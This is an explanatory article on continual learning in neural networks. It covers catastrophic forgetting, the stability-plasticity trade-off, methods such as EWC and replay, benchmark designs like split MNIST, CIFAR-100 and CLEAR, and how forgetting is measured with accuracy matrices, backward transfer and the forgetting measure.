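# Continual learning benchmarks: how forgetting and new-task learning are measured

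## What is continual learning, and what do stability and plasticity mean?

Continual learning is the training of one machine-learning model on a series of tasks, one after another. The aim is for the model to learn each new task and still be able to do the old ones. Some researchers call it incremental or lifelong learning. A task is usually a dataset with its own questions and answers, such as labelled photographs of birds, followed by labelled photographs of cars. While the model trains on the cars, it has little or no access to the birds, but at the end it has to do well on both. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this restriction on access to old data in its formal definition.

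Without that restriction, one could simply put all the data together and train again. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend to do this, retraining the whole network from scratch every so often despite the high computing costs. Sometimes they can't, because some of the old data are unavailable. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a model at Bosch that predicts machine maintenance and had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep it all. In other cases the old data are proprietary, or nobody recorded them.

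### Why training on a second task damages the first

A neural network computes its answers using weights, which are numbers set during training. Training measures how wrong the answers are with a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Using the gradient, it repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When training moves on to task 2, it computes the loss only on task 2's examples, so the loss no longer measures performance on task 1. But the network uses the same weights for both tasks, so every adjustment that improves its answers on task 2 also changes its answers on task 1.

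A model with only two weights can show forgetting. Suppose its answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task 1 is a single example, the input (1, 1) with the right answer 2. Task 2 is the input (1, 0) with the right answer 0. Training on task 1 raises both weights equally until w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, where the model correctly answers 2. When training on task 2 begins, the model answers 1 instead of 0. The input multiplies w₂ by zero, so training changes only w₁, which drops to 0. The model now gets task 2 right, but its answer to task 1 has fallen from 2 to 1.

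The model has enough capacity for both tasks, since it gets both examples right with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. Training on the two together finds exactly that setting. Training on task 2 alone never does, because nothing pushes w₂ upwards without the first example. Real networks behave in the same way. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that loses its first task under sequential training can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting.

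For a network of any size, a small gradient descent step of size η on task 2's loss L₂ changes task 1's loss L₁ by roughly −η ∇L₁·∇L₂. If the two gradients conflict, ∇L₁·∇L₂ is negative and L₁ rises. Just after training on task 1, ∇L₁ is close to zero, so the first increase in L₁ comes from its curvature, and the conflict appears once the weights have started to move. The product is a sum over all the weights, and *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) breaks down that sum for large language models. While the model learned new material, updates to between 50% and 75% of the parameters raised the loss on the old material. Updates to the remaining 25% to 50% lowered it, but generally too little to compensate.

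Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the rapid and drastic loss of what a network had learned, caused by learning something else. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues speculated that the loss might be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that this was too optimistic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment, in which they trained a small network on 17 "ones" sums (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it knew them thoroughly, and then on 17 "twos" sums. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was 0%.

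The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with people. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs too, but gradually.

### The dilemma

Freezing the weights would stop the forgetting, but it would also stop the model from learning anything new. In the two-weight model, fixing both weights at 1 after the first task keeps performance on that task perfect, but the model will always answer 1 to the second example, where the right answer is 0. This is the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability means keeping what the model learned before, and plasticity means being able to learn what is new. When both depend on the same weights, increasing one tends to reduce the other. French traces the term to work by Grossberg in 1982 and by Carpenter and Grossberg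 in 1987, and describes catastrophic forgetting as a radical case of this more general problem.

Too much stability can also cause a failure, which psychologists call entrenchment, in which early learning becomes so fixed that later material is hard to learn. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place entrenchment and catastrophic forgetting at opposite ends of a single continuum. In classic neural networks, weight corrections shrink as a unit's output approaches 0 or 1, so once early training has driven the outputs to those extremes, even a large error barely changes the weights. Mermillod and colleagues connect this with the finding that adults process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later.

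An experiment at DeepMind shows both ends in one set-up. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had scrambled in a fixed way, then the same digits under a second fixed scrambling, then under a third. Plain training forgot the earlier versions. Next they added a penalty for moving any weight away from its old value, equally strong for all weights. The network now held on to the old task much better, but it couldn't learn the new one properly. Their own method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the penalty depend on how much each weight matters to the old task. In place of the new task's loss alone, training minimises

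L(θ) = L₂(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of task 1, and Fᵢ estimates how sharply task 1's loss would rise if that weight moved. The number λ sets how much the old task counts against the new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old position, stiffer for the weights that matter more. With it, the network learned the new scrambling well and kept the old one.

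EWC reduces the trade-off between stability and plasticity but doesn't remove it. In a replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly worse learning of new tasks. In the two-weight model, for example, both weights matter equally to task 1, so EWC leaves w₂ unchanged and moves w₁ only part of the way from 1 to 0, by an amount that depends on λ. Both answers are then partly wrong. The good solution requires w₂ to rise while w₁ falls, but EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can't encourage that combination. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on real networks being large enough to have many good settings, so that one for the new task is probably close to the old one.

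*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from never changing. It argues for assessing stability and plasticity together, since a method can preserve old abilities simply by restricting further learning. It also distinguishes forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which changes from earlier training accumulate until the model has trouble learning anything new. Loss of plasticity can happen even without a penalty on the weights.

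### What the benchmarks compare

Many methods treat a network as two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is the layers that turn an input into features, a list of numbers describing, for example, what is in a picture. The head is the final layer, which turns features into an answer. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the head of a language model is the layer that produces the output words. Tasks usually share the backbone. They may also share the head, or each task may have its own, which only helps if the model knows which task an input belongs to.

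EWC is the standard example of weight regularisation, the family of methods that penalise changes to important weights. Distillation instead preserves the network's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced a version that records the old network's responses to the new task's images, then trains the updated network on the new labels while keeping its responses through the old head roughly the same. This requires no old images, though the new ones may be a poor substitute for them.

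Replay stores examples from earlier tasks in a replay buffer and mixes them into later training. In the two-weight model, one stored example is enough to prevent forgetting. Replay was called rehearsal in the 1990s, and *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) calls it the most popular strategy today.

Network expansion adds new components for new tasks and often freezes the old ones. In the extreme case, each task gets its own network. This eliminates interference between tasks, but they can't benefit from each other and the model grows with every new task.

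The last family starts from a backbone pretrained on a very large dataset and keeps it frozen. A simple version averages the features of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a wider shift towards pretrained models, including methods that train only a small set of added parameters.

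These labels are loose. Wang and colleagues sort the field into five groups, van de Ven and colleagues sort it into six, and many methods combine approaches from several groups.

Benchmarks compare continual learning methods with two baselines. The lower baseline is usually sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) specifies that it uses no replay buffer, no task-specific parameters and no penalty. The upper baseline is usually joint training, which uses the data from all tasks so far together. Li and Hoiem treat it as an upper bound on what their own method can reach.

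A method can score below joint training without having forgotten anything, so the gap between the two baselines doesn't measure forgetting alone. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. They split image datasets at random into four chunks, trained a model on one chunk at a time, and saved a frozen copy of the backbone after each. They then trained a new classifier on the features of all the copies together, so that nothing learned earlier was lost. This combined model beat sequential fine-tuning but fell short of a model trained on all the chunks so far together. Hess and colleagues think that a model finds some useful features only when it trains on the examples together. Their replay results fit this explanation. A buffer with about 15% of the old images roughly matched the saved copies, and one with about 30% closed half of the remaining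 gap to joint training. They tested image models of moderate size, and they don't claim that the effect is as large as forgetting usually is.

### What a low score can mean

Researchers divide each task's examples into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to compute the gradients that update the model, and hold back the test set until the end to measure how well the model does on examples it hasn't seen. They use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the step size, the size of the replay buffer or the λ in EWC. Li and Hoiem, for instance, chose one setting of their distillation loss by trying several values on held-out data. They also show that increasing the weight on the old task's loss favours the old task at the expense of the new one. The same method can therefore appear to forget old tasks or to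 learn new ones poorly, depending on the value of one hyperparameter.

Suppose a model trained on five tasks in sequence ends with a score of 20% on the third. It may have reached 90% just after training on that task, then forgotten most of what it learned while training on tasks 4 and 5. Or it may never have scored above 20%, because the method limited changes to the weights so strictly to protect tasks 1 and 2 that the model could learn little of task 3. The final score is the same in both cases, but forgetting calls for a stronger penalty on changes to the weights, while failure to learn calls for a weaker one.

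Averaging accuracy over tasks makes it harder to tell whether a model has forgotten old tasks or failed to learn new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another with 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Both average 50%, although one has forgotten the old task and the other has failed to learn the new one. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test the model on each task at least twice, right after it has trained on that task and again at the end. Most benchmarks record the score on every task so far after each stage of training.

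## What do the standard benchmarks ask a model to do?

A continual learning benchmark consists of a dataset, a way of splitting it into tasks, and a rule about what information comes with each test example. The rule can affect scores more than the dataset does. On one dataset of handwritten digits, with the same tasks in the same order, EWC scores 99% under one rule and 20% under another.

### Three ways to test the same model

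Split MNIST divides MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of digits, into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) used it to explain three test conditions. Suppose a model has trained on all five tasks and the test image shows a 2.

In task-incremental learning, the model gets the image together with the number of its task. It only has to choose between 2 and 3.

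In domain-incremental learning, the model receives only the image and must classify it as the first or second digit of its pair. The first digits are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the model is in effect classifying digits as even or odd. It can do this without identifying which task the image came from.

In class-incremental learning, the model also gets only the image, but it has to choose among all ten digits, so it must work out which task the image belongs to as well as the answer within that task.

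*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) writes each condition as a function the model has to learn. For an input x, a task c and a label y within that task, the function is (x, c) → y in task-incremental learning, x → y in domain-incremental learning, and x → (c, y) in class-incremental learning. Learning several musical instruments is task-incremental because a player always knows which instrument she is holding. Learning to drive in different weather is domain-incremental because the job stays the same and only the weather changes.

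In classification, telling the model which task an example comes from is often artificial. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, give the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. One would expect it to also tell cats from cows, but task-incremental tests don't measure this.

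Older papers call a network multi-head if each task has its own head, and single-head if all tasks share one. These terms roughly match the test conditions, but van de Ven and Tolias point out that they describe the network, not the test. A network with one head can still use the task's identity in its hidden layers. "Single-head split MNIST" can also mean either of two tests. According to Hsu and colleagues in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018), split MNIST began as a multi-head benchmark. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, then proposed a single-head version with ten possible answers, and van de Ven and Tolias proposed another with two.

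### What the test condition does to the score

Van de Ven and Tolias trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, for 2,000 steps on each pair of digits. They ran each method under every condition it could handle and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They tested EWC, Li and Hoiem's distillation method (Learning without Forgetting, or LwF), and two kinds of replay. Deep generative replay trains a second network to produce images like the earlier ones and mixes them into later training. iCaRL (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2016) stores real images, up to 2,000 in these experiments. It replays them and uses them to compute the class prototypes by which it classifies new images. The scores below are average test accuracy over the five tasks at the end of training, in percent.

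| Method on split MNIST | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| LwF | 99.57 | 71.50 | 23.85 |
| Deep generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 94.57 |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

After the final task, the network labels every image 8 or 9. It therefore scores almost 100% on that task and 0% on the other four, which gives the 19.90% average. While it trains on 8s and 9s, no other digit is ever the right answer, so training keeps lowering the other eight outputs. *iCaRL* shows the same pattern on photographs, where a fine-tuned network predicted only the last batch of classes it had trained on.

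The other two fine-tuning scores should be compared with guessing, which gets 50% when there are two possible answers. If the network scores about 99% on the last pair in the domain-incremental test, it must average about 49% on the four earlier pairs, which is no better than guessing. The same calculation for the task-incremental test gives about 84% on the earlier pairs. In that test, each pair has its own output units, which later training doesn't change, so the forgetting comes only from changes in the hidden layers.

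EWC nearly matches joint training when the model knows the task, but in the class-incremental test it does no better than fine-tuning. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias hypothesize that with EWC, the network doesn't learn to tell apart digits from different tasks. EWC is meant to preserve what the network learned about telling 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but naming a digit also requires telling 1 from 2, which neither task covers. Replay provides that training by putting 1s and 2s in the same round. This hypothesis fits the table well, since the two methods above 90% in the last column both bring old and new classes together.

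Their 2022 paper repeats the comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. They ran each experiment with ten seeds. All methods used frozen convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes. In the table below, experience replay means ordinary replay of stored images, with 100 stored per class, or a fifth of the training data.

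| Method on Split CIFAR-100 | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Deep generative replay | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| Experience replay | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Separate network per task | 76.83 | – | – |
| Joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

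Fine-tuning fails here as it did on the digits. A model that scored 77% on the last ten classes and 0% on the other ninety would average 7.7%. EWC again does well only when it is given the task identity. Deep generative replay drops from about 90% on digits to under 10% on photographs in the class-incremental test. Photographs are much harder to generate than digits, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that this method scales.

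The separate-networks approach divides the available parameters among ten small networks, one per task, so it can't forget anything. In the task-incremental column, it scores 76.83%, slightly above both EWC and experience replay. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the field's standard for task-incremental learning has been too low. Beating fine-tuning shows only that a method reduces forgetting. To beat the separate networks, a method has to use what it learned on one task to do better on another, and most of the methods they tested didn't manage that.

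The domain-incremental column is harder to interpret. Splitting CIFAR-100 into groups of ten classes gives each class an arbitrary position in its group, and the model has to predict that position without knowing the group. Unrelated classes therefore share the same answer, which probably explains why even joint training reaches only 46.85%. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that datasets split by class are less natural for domain-incremental learning.

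### Building the task sequences

Most image benchmarks turn an ordinary dataset into a series of tasks by permuting its pixels or splitting it up. In Permuted MNIST, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to test EWC, every task contains all ten digits but has its own shuffling of the pixels. The model usually has to name the digit without being told which shuffling was used, so the test is domain-incremental.

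A sequence usually has about ten shufflings, but Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias describe an earlier comparison by Masse and colleagues that used 100. Synaptic intelligence, a weight-regularisation method similar to EWC, averaged about 82% accuracy at the end of the sequence. Adding a technique that switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task raised this to about 95%. But the network needs to be given the task's identity to switch off the right units, so the two scores come from different test conditions, and the improvement depends on this extra information.

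Splitting a dataset gives each task its own classes. Rebuffi and colleagues found no agreed procedure for class-incremental tests, so they proposed one in *iCaRL*. The experimenter puts the classes in a random order, trains the model on one batch of classes at a time, and after each batch tests it on all the classes so far. They applied this to CIFAR-100, which has 500 training and 100 test images per class, in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes. They also applied it to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using either 100 classes in batches of ten or all 1,000 in batches of 100. The benchmark now called ImageNet-100 is based on the 100-class version. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) also uses full ImageNet in ten stages, with about 1.28 million training images.

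The number of classes in each batch has a large effect on the results. When CIFAR-100 arrived two classes at a time, iCaRL averaged 57.0% over all the stages and a class-incremental version of LwF averaged 11.7%. With 50 classes at a time, they averaged 68.6% and 64.5%, so the gap shrank from 45 points to four. "Split CIFAR-100" is therefore a family of benchmarks, commonly with ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five, and a score means little without the number of tasks.

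Some sequences start with a much larger task. *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers* (2021) uses 60 of CIFAR-100's classes in the first stage and adds the other 40 in eight stages of five, with only five training images per new class. For CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, it starts with half of the 200 classes. This setup resembles a product that ships with a well-trained model and then needs small updates, but it also rewards stability. A model that keeps 75% accuracy on the 60 original classes and learns none of the 40 new ones still scores 45% over all 100. In the iCaRL experiments, a network that froze its features after the first batch scored lower than the distillation method on CIFAR-100 and the 100-class version of ImageNet, but higher on full ImageNet, where the first batch had 100 classes.

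### One pass or many

Van de Ven and colleagues let the model go over a task's data repeatedly before moving on, which is called offline training. In online training, the data arrive in small batches and the model sees each example only once, unless it keeps that example in a replay buffer. In *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) consider online training more realistic, because a system may not be able to store even the current task's data.

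One experiment split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and trained the model on them in a single pass. Testing was class-incremental, meaning the model had to choose among all the classes without being told which task an image came from. Fine-tuning and a version of EWC both scored 3.7%, equivalent to 74% accuracy on the last five classes and zero on the rest. Experience replay scored 7.6% with 1,000 stored images and 18.4% with 10,000. Joint training reached 49.7%, but it used 70 passes through the data, so the gap between it and replay reflects both forgetting and what the model failed to learn in one pass.

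A method that makes only a single pass over the data can still be slow. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) give the example of GEM in *The CLEAR Benchmark*. GEM is a well-known online method that uses each example once but solves a computationally demanding optimisation problem at every update.

### Which classes come together, and in what order

Because experimenters usually assign classes to tasks at random, similar classes can land in different tasks. *Tree-CNN* (2018) lists one such division of CIFAR-100. The first batch includes otters, chairs, bridges and sweet peppers, while beavers are in the fifth batch and seals in the seventh. A class-incremental test on this sequence would require the model to tell otters from beavers and seals, even though they never appeared together in training, whereas a task-incremental test would not.

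Another shuffle could put all three animals in the same task, so researchers average results over several shuffles. Rebuffi and colleagues ran CIFAR-100 with ten class orders, and Mai and colleagues used 15 random assignments of classes to tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues drew a new assignment for every seed. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one lucky order, but it also hides how much the order matters, such as whether a method does well when similar classes arrive together and badly when they arrive apart.

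### Are these fair tests of continual learning?

Farquhar and Gal argued in 2018 that the field was moving to harder datasets without fixing flaws in the design of its experiments. They wanted tests to include more than two tasks, with later tasks resembling earlier ones and all tasks sharing an output layer. They also wanted tests to provide no task labels at test time and to rule out unrestricted retraining on old tasks. At the time, no weight-regularisation method had succeeded on a test that met all five requirements. Their objection to multi-head tests, which give each task its own output layer, has held up well. Chaudhry and colleagues had also found the multi-head version of split MNIST much easier, and van de Ven and Tolias's results show how much easier it is.

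Farquhar and Gal called permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case". A newly shuffled image looks nothing like the earlier ones, so the network's predictions for it are uncertain. In most real settings, new things are easily confused with old ones, and the network misclassifies them with high confidence. Farquhar and Gal compare permuted MNIST to randomly rewiring a Mars rover's sensors, which a change of terrain would not do. They add that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the test in 2013 to find out whether networks have high-level concepts that they can reattach to new pixel positions. Other researchers later adopted it as a continual learning benchmark.

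The domain-incremental experiments of van de Ven and Tolias support this criticism. EWC scored 94.31% on permuted MNIST, where guessing gets 10%, but only 63.95% on split MNIST, where guessing gets 50%. Anyone who had tested EWC only on permuted MNIST would have thought the problem was nearly solved. By 2022, according to van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, researchers had largely stopped using permuted MNIST because it was too artificial.

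Split datasets also switch suddenly from one task to the next, and once a task is over, its classes never appear again in training. Lin and colleagues argue that sudden changes are unnatural and may make the problem unnecessarily hard, because what a model learned from past tasks doesn't help with future ones. In practice, old classes also tend to return. When a model has to learn a new species from wildlife camera photos, familiar species still appear in them, so the new data itself replays the old classes.

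Researchers can make tasks recur in an artificial sequence. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a version of permuted MNIST in which every second task repeats the first pixel shuffling, while the tasks in between never repeat. It also shuffles the labels, so that little of what the model learns on one task helps with a different one. If the model does better each time the first task returns, most of that improvement should come from remembering that task.

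This example also shows why researchers keep using artificial sequences, which let them change one thing, such as whether a task returns, and see what happens. Van de Ven and colleagues agree that sharply separated tasks don't reflect the changes a model would meet in the real world, but find them convenient for studying each test condition on its own. That is a good reason to use artificial sequences in experiments about causes, but not to predict which method will work best in an application.

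### Natural streams

CLEAR, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, uses natural changes in how things look over time. They sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs by upload date, from 2004 to 2014, and split the series into 11 equal periods. For ten of these periods, they collected 300 labelled images for each of 11 classes. Ten classes are things whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and the eleventh is a background class. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find candidate images, then paid crowd workers to remove the mistakes. The classes stay the same throughout, so the test is domain-incremental.

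Forgetting was a much smaller problem on CLEAR than on split datasets. A network trained with EWC averaged 76.6% on each period just after learning it and 76.5% on earlier periods. With experience replay, the scores were 77.3% and 79.3%, so the network did slightly better on earlier periods. Accuracy on the next period was lower, at 75.6% with replay and 74.3% with EWC. Lin and colleagues conclude that testing on images from the same period as the training data overstates how well a deployed model will do. They propose training on each period's labelled images and testing on the next period's. Every labelled image can then be used first for testing and later for training, but this leaves no unseen images from earlier periods, so the protocol can't measure forgetting.

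Natural streams can also change how methods rank. GDumb is a deliberately simple method that discards the old network and trains a new one from scratch on a stored, balanced set of examples. In single-pass tests on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 stored images, Mai and colleagues found that GDumb scored 28.8% and experience replay 18.4%. On CLEAR, experience replay averaged 79.0% and GDumb only 68.4%. The data isn't the only difference between these experiments, since CLEAR allows repeated passes and never adds a class. But Mai and colleagues found the same reversal within their own study. In their domain-incremental test on CORe50, a set of 50 objects filmed under varying light and backgrounds, experience replay scored 30.0% and GDumb 11.5%. Discarding the old network reduces accuracy much more when tasks overlap than when they have little in common.

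### Who decides where a task ends?

Even in a natural stream like CLEAR, someone has to choose where one task ends and the next begins. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained a model to forecast internet traffic, using 40 weeks of data from a Czech provider split into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. For fine-tuning, the measured forgetting, in thousandths of the squared forecasting error, was 0.08 with 9-day tasks, 0.11 with 30-day tasks and 5.71 with 44-day tasks. The ranking of methods also changed, with EWC going from the highest average error of the four methods with 9-day tasks to the lowest with 44-day tasks.

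Some of this may be an artefact, because Filat and colleagues rescaled the target values separately within each task, so task length also affects the scale of the errors. They also studied only one kind of data. Still, a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of window is weak evidence for any method.

*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account that distinguishes the stream of data, the cut that divides it into tasks, and the learner. Similarity, for example, can mean how alike two stretches of data are, how alike two tasks are after the cut, or how much two tasks overlap in the network's features. Researchers often don't specify which they mean.

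Korte and colleagues tested the effect of dividing training into tasks by having a small network learn to imitate another whose weights changed smoothly over time. They divided this path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total amount of training fixed. With more tasks, the network had larger final errors on the parts of the path that differed most from its end, but it remembered the similar parts better, even when it had learned them early. Reversing the task order reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling the tasks removed any link between a task's position and how well the network remembered it. The experiments used toy networks, and Korte and colleagues leave tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

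They also reviewed widely used benchmarks and found that none varied how suddenly the data change while keeping fixed whether the model sees them in repeatable blocks or in a single pass. So if a method does better on CLEAR than on Split CIFAR-100, we can't tell from the benchmarks alone whether gradual change is the reason. If a training method ignores task boundaries, moving them can also change the forgetting score without changing the trained network, because the score compares accuracy on a task just after training with accuracy later.

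## How is forgetting measured?

Most measures of forgetting use the accuracy matrix, a table of test scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, build it by testing the model on every task each time it finishes training on one. The entry a(k,j) is the accuracy on task j after training through task k. Row k therefore contains the accuracy on every task at that point in training, and reading down column j shows how accuracy on task j changes as the model trains on more tasks.

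The matrix below has four tasks. Its first column comes from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), and the other numbers are hypothetical.

| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.7 | | | |
| Task 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | | |
| Task 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | |
| Task 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The diagonal, from 0.7 at the top left to 0.9 at the bottom right, holds the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. The cells below the diagonal hold accuracy on earlier tasks. The blank cells would hold accuracy on tasks the model hasn't trained on yet. Some researchers use those values to measure forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on later ones.

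### Averaging the matrix

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) Σⱼ a(T,j), with j running from 1 to T.

Here it is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.675. Average incremental accuracy takes the mean of every row, then averages those means:

A(k) = (1/k) Σⱼ a(k,j), with j running from 1 to k

Average incremental accuracy = (1/T) Σₖ A(k), with k running from 1 to T.

The row means are 0.70, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.675, which average 0.731. The name comes from *iCaRL*, and *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) still uses this average as its primary metric. *Learn or Recall?* (2023) reports final average accuracy in the main text and the average over stages in an appendix. If tasks have different numbers of classes, a plain mean gives a class in a small task more influence than one in a large task. *Class-incremental learning* (2020),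 a survey, corrects this by weighting each task by its number of classes.

Average incremental accuracy weights early scores heavily. The first row has only one entry, a(1,1), so that entry counts as much as all the final scores together. In a class-incremental test, the first row is also usually the easiest, because the model has the fewest classes to choose from. A method can therefore have a high average incremental accuracy but a low final accuracy. The 57.0% that iCaRL reached on CIFAR-100 with two classes at a time is an average over 50 stages, so it isn't comparable to a final accuracy from another paper.

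### Backward transfer and the forgetting measure

Backward transfer (BWT), as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it, compares the final score on each old task with the score from just after the model learned it:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [a(T,j) − a(j,j)], with j running from 1 to T−1.

The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. In the example, the three differences are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, so BWT is −0.2. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved performance on earlier ones.

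The forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues uses the best earlier score instead:

Average forgetting, F, is the mean drop in a model's accuracy on earlier tasks after it has trained on all T tasks in a sequence. For each earlier task, the drop is the model's best accuracy on that task at any stage before the last, minus its accuracy after the last stage. If a(l,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task l, then F = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [max a(l,j) − a(T,j)], where j runs from 1 to T−1 and the maximum is taken over the stages l before the last.

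In the example, the losses are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so F is 0.233.

Chaudhry and colleagues illustrate the difference between BWT and the forgetting measure with a model whose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 just after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of the next three tasks. BWT counts a loss of 0.2 because it compares only the first and last of these values. The forgetting measure gives 0.3 because it compares the last value with the highest earlier one, the 0.8 reached after training on task 2.

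The gain can't be detected from the forgetting measure alone either. A task that ran 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 would also score 0.3, so both numbers are needed. The best score can't be lower than the score just after learning, so F is always at least as large as −BWT, as *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out. The sum of F and BWT is the average rise from a task's score just after learning to its best score before the last stage. In the example this is 0.033, because one of the three tasks rose by 0.1.

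Taking a maximum can also overstate forgetting. If accuracy on an old task fluctuates randomly by a point or two from stage to stage, the maximum selects a stage where accuracy was high by chance, so the forgetting measure tends to be positive even when the model has lost nothing. This is more likely in longer sequences, because the maximum is taken over more stages.

### Forgetting depends on what the model learned first

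Forgetting scores should be reported with accuracy, because a model that learned little has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 versions of MNIST, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, three approaches reached almost the same final average accuracy (ACC): 0.53 for sequential fine-tuning, 0.55 for EWC and 0.56 for a separate small network per task. Their backward transfer (BWT), the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones, was −0.08, −0.19 and zero, respectively. Adding the lost accuracy back to ACC shows that EWC had learned the tasks to about 73% on average before falling to 55%, while the separate networks reached only 56% but forgot nothing.

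Fine-tuning forgot much more when it trained for longer. With five passes per task instead of one, its BWT went from −0.08 to −0.40. This was partly because it reached about 81% accuracy on each new task instead of 61%, so it had more accuracy to lose. But its final accuracy also fell, from 53% to 43%, so the extra training left the model less accurate overall.

An extreme case comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained three agents on six Atari games in sequence. One of them, TES-SAC, had a low forgetting score but played the games at close to random level. Alyahya and colleagues attribute the low forgetting score to this failure to learn. Researchers usually measure such a failure with learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal, and intransigence, which compares the diagonal with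 a reference model.

Class-incremental tests also complicate the measurement because they get harder as classes are added. When CIFAR-100 arrives ten classes at a time, the model chooses among 10 classes in its first test and among 100 in its last. Accuracy on the first ten classes would probably fall even for a model that had all the data throughout, yet BWT and the forgetting measure both count that fall as forgetting. *Class-incremental learning* therefore uses average accuracy as its main metric.

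Accuracy can also miss a decline. If the probability that a network assigns to the right class falls from 95% to 40%, the answer stays correct as long as every other class is below 40%. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) proposes six metrics that use these probabilities, including the rank of the right class, its probability, and how close the network is to choosing a wrong class. Such metrics can give early warning, but a lower probability on a correct answer isn't yet an error.

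### The same names for different formulas

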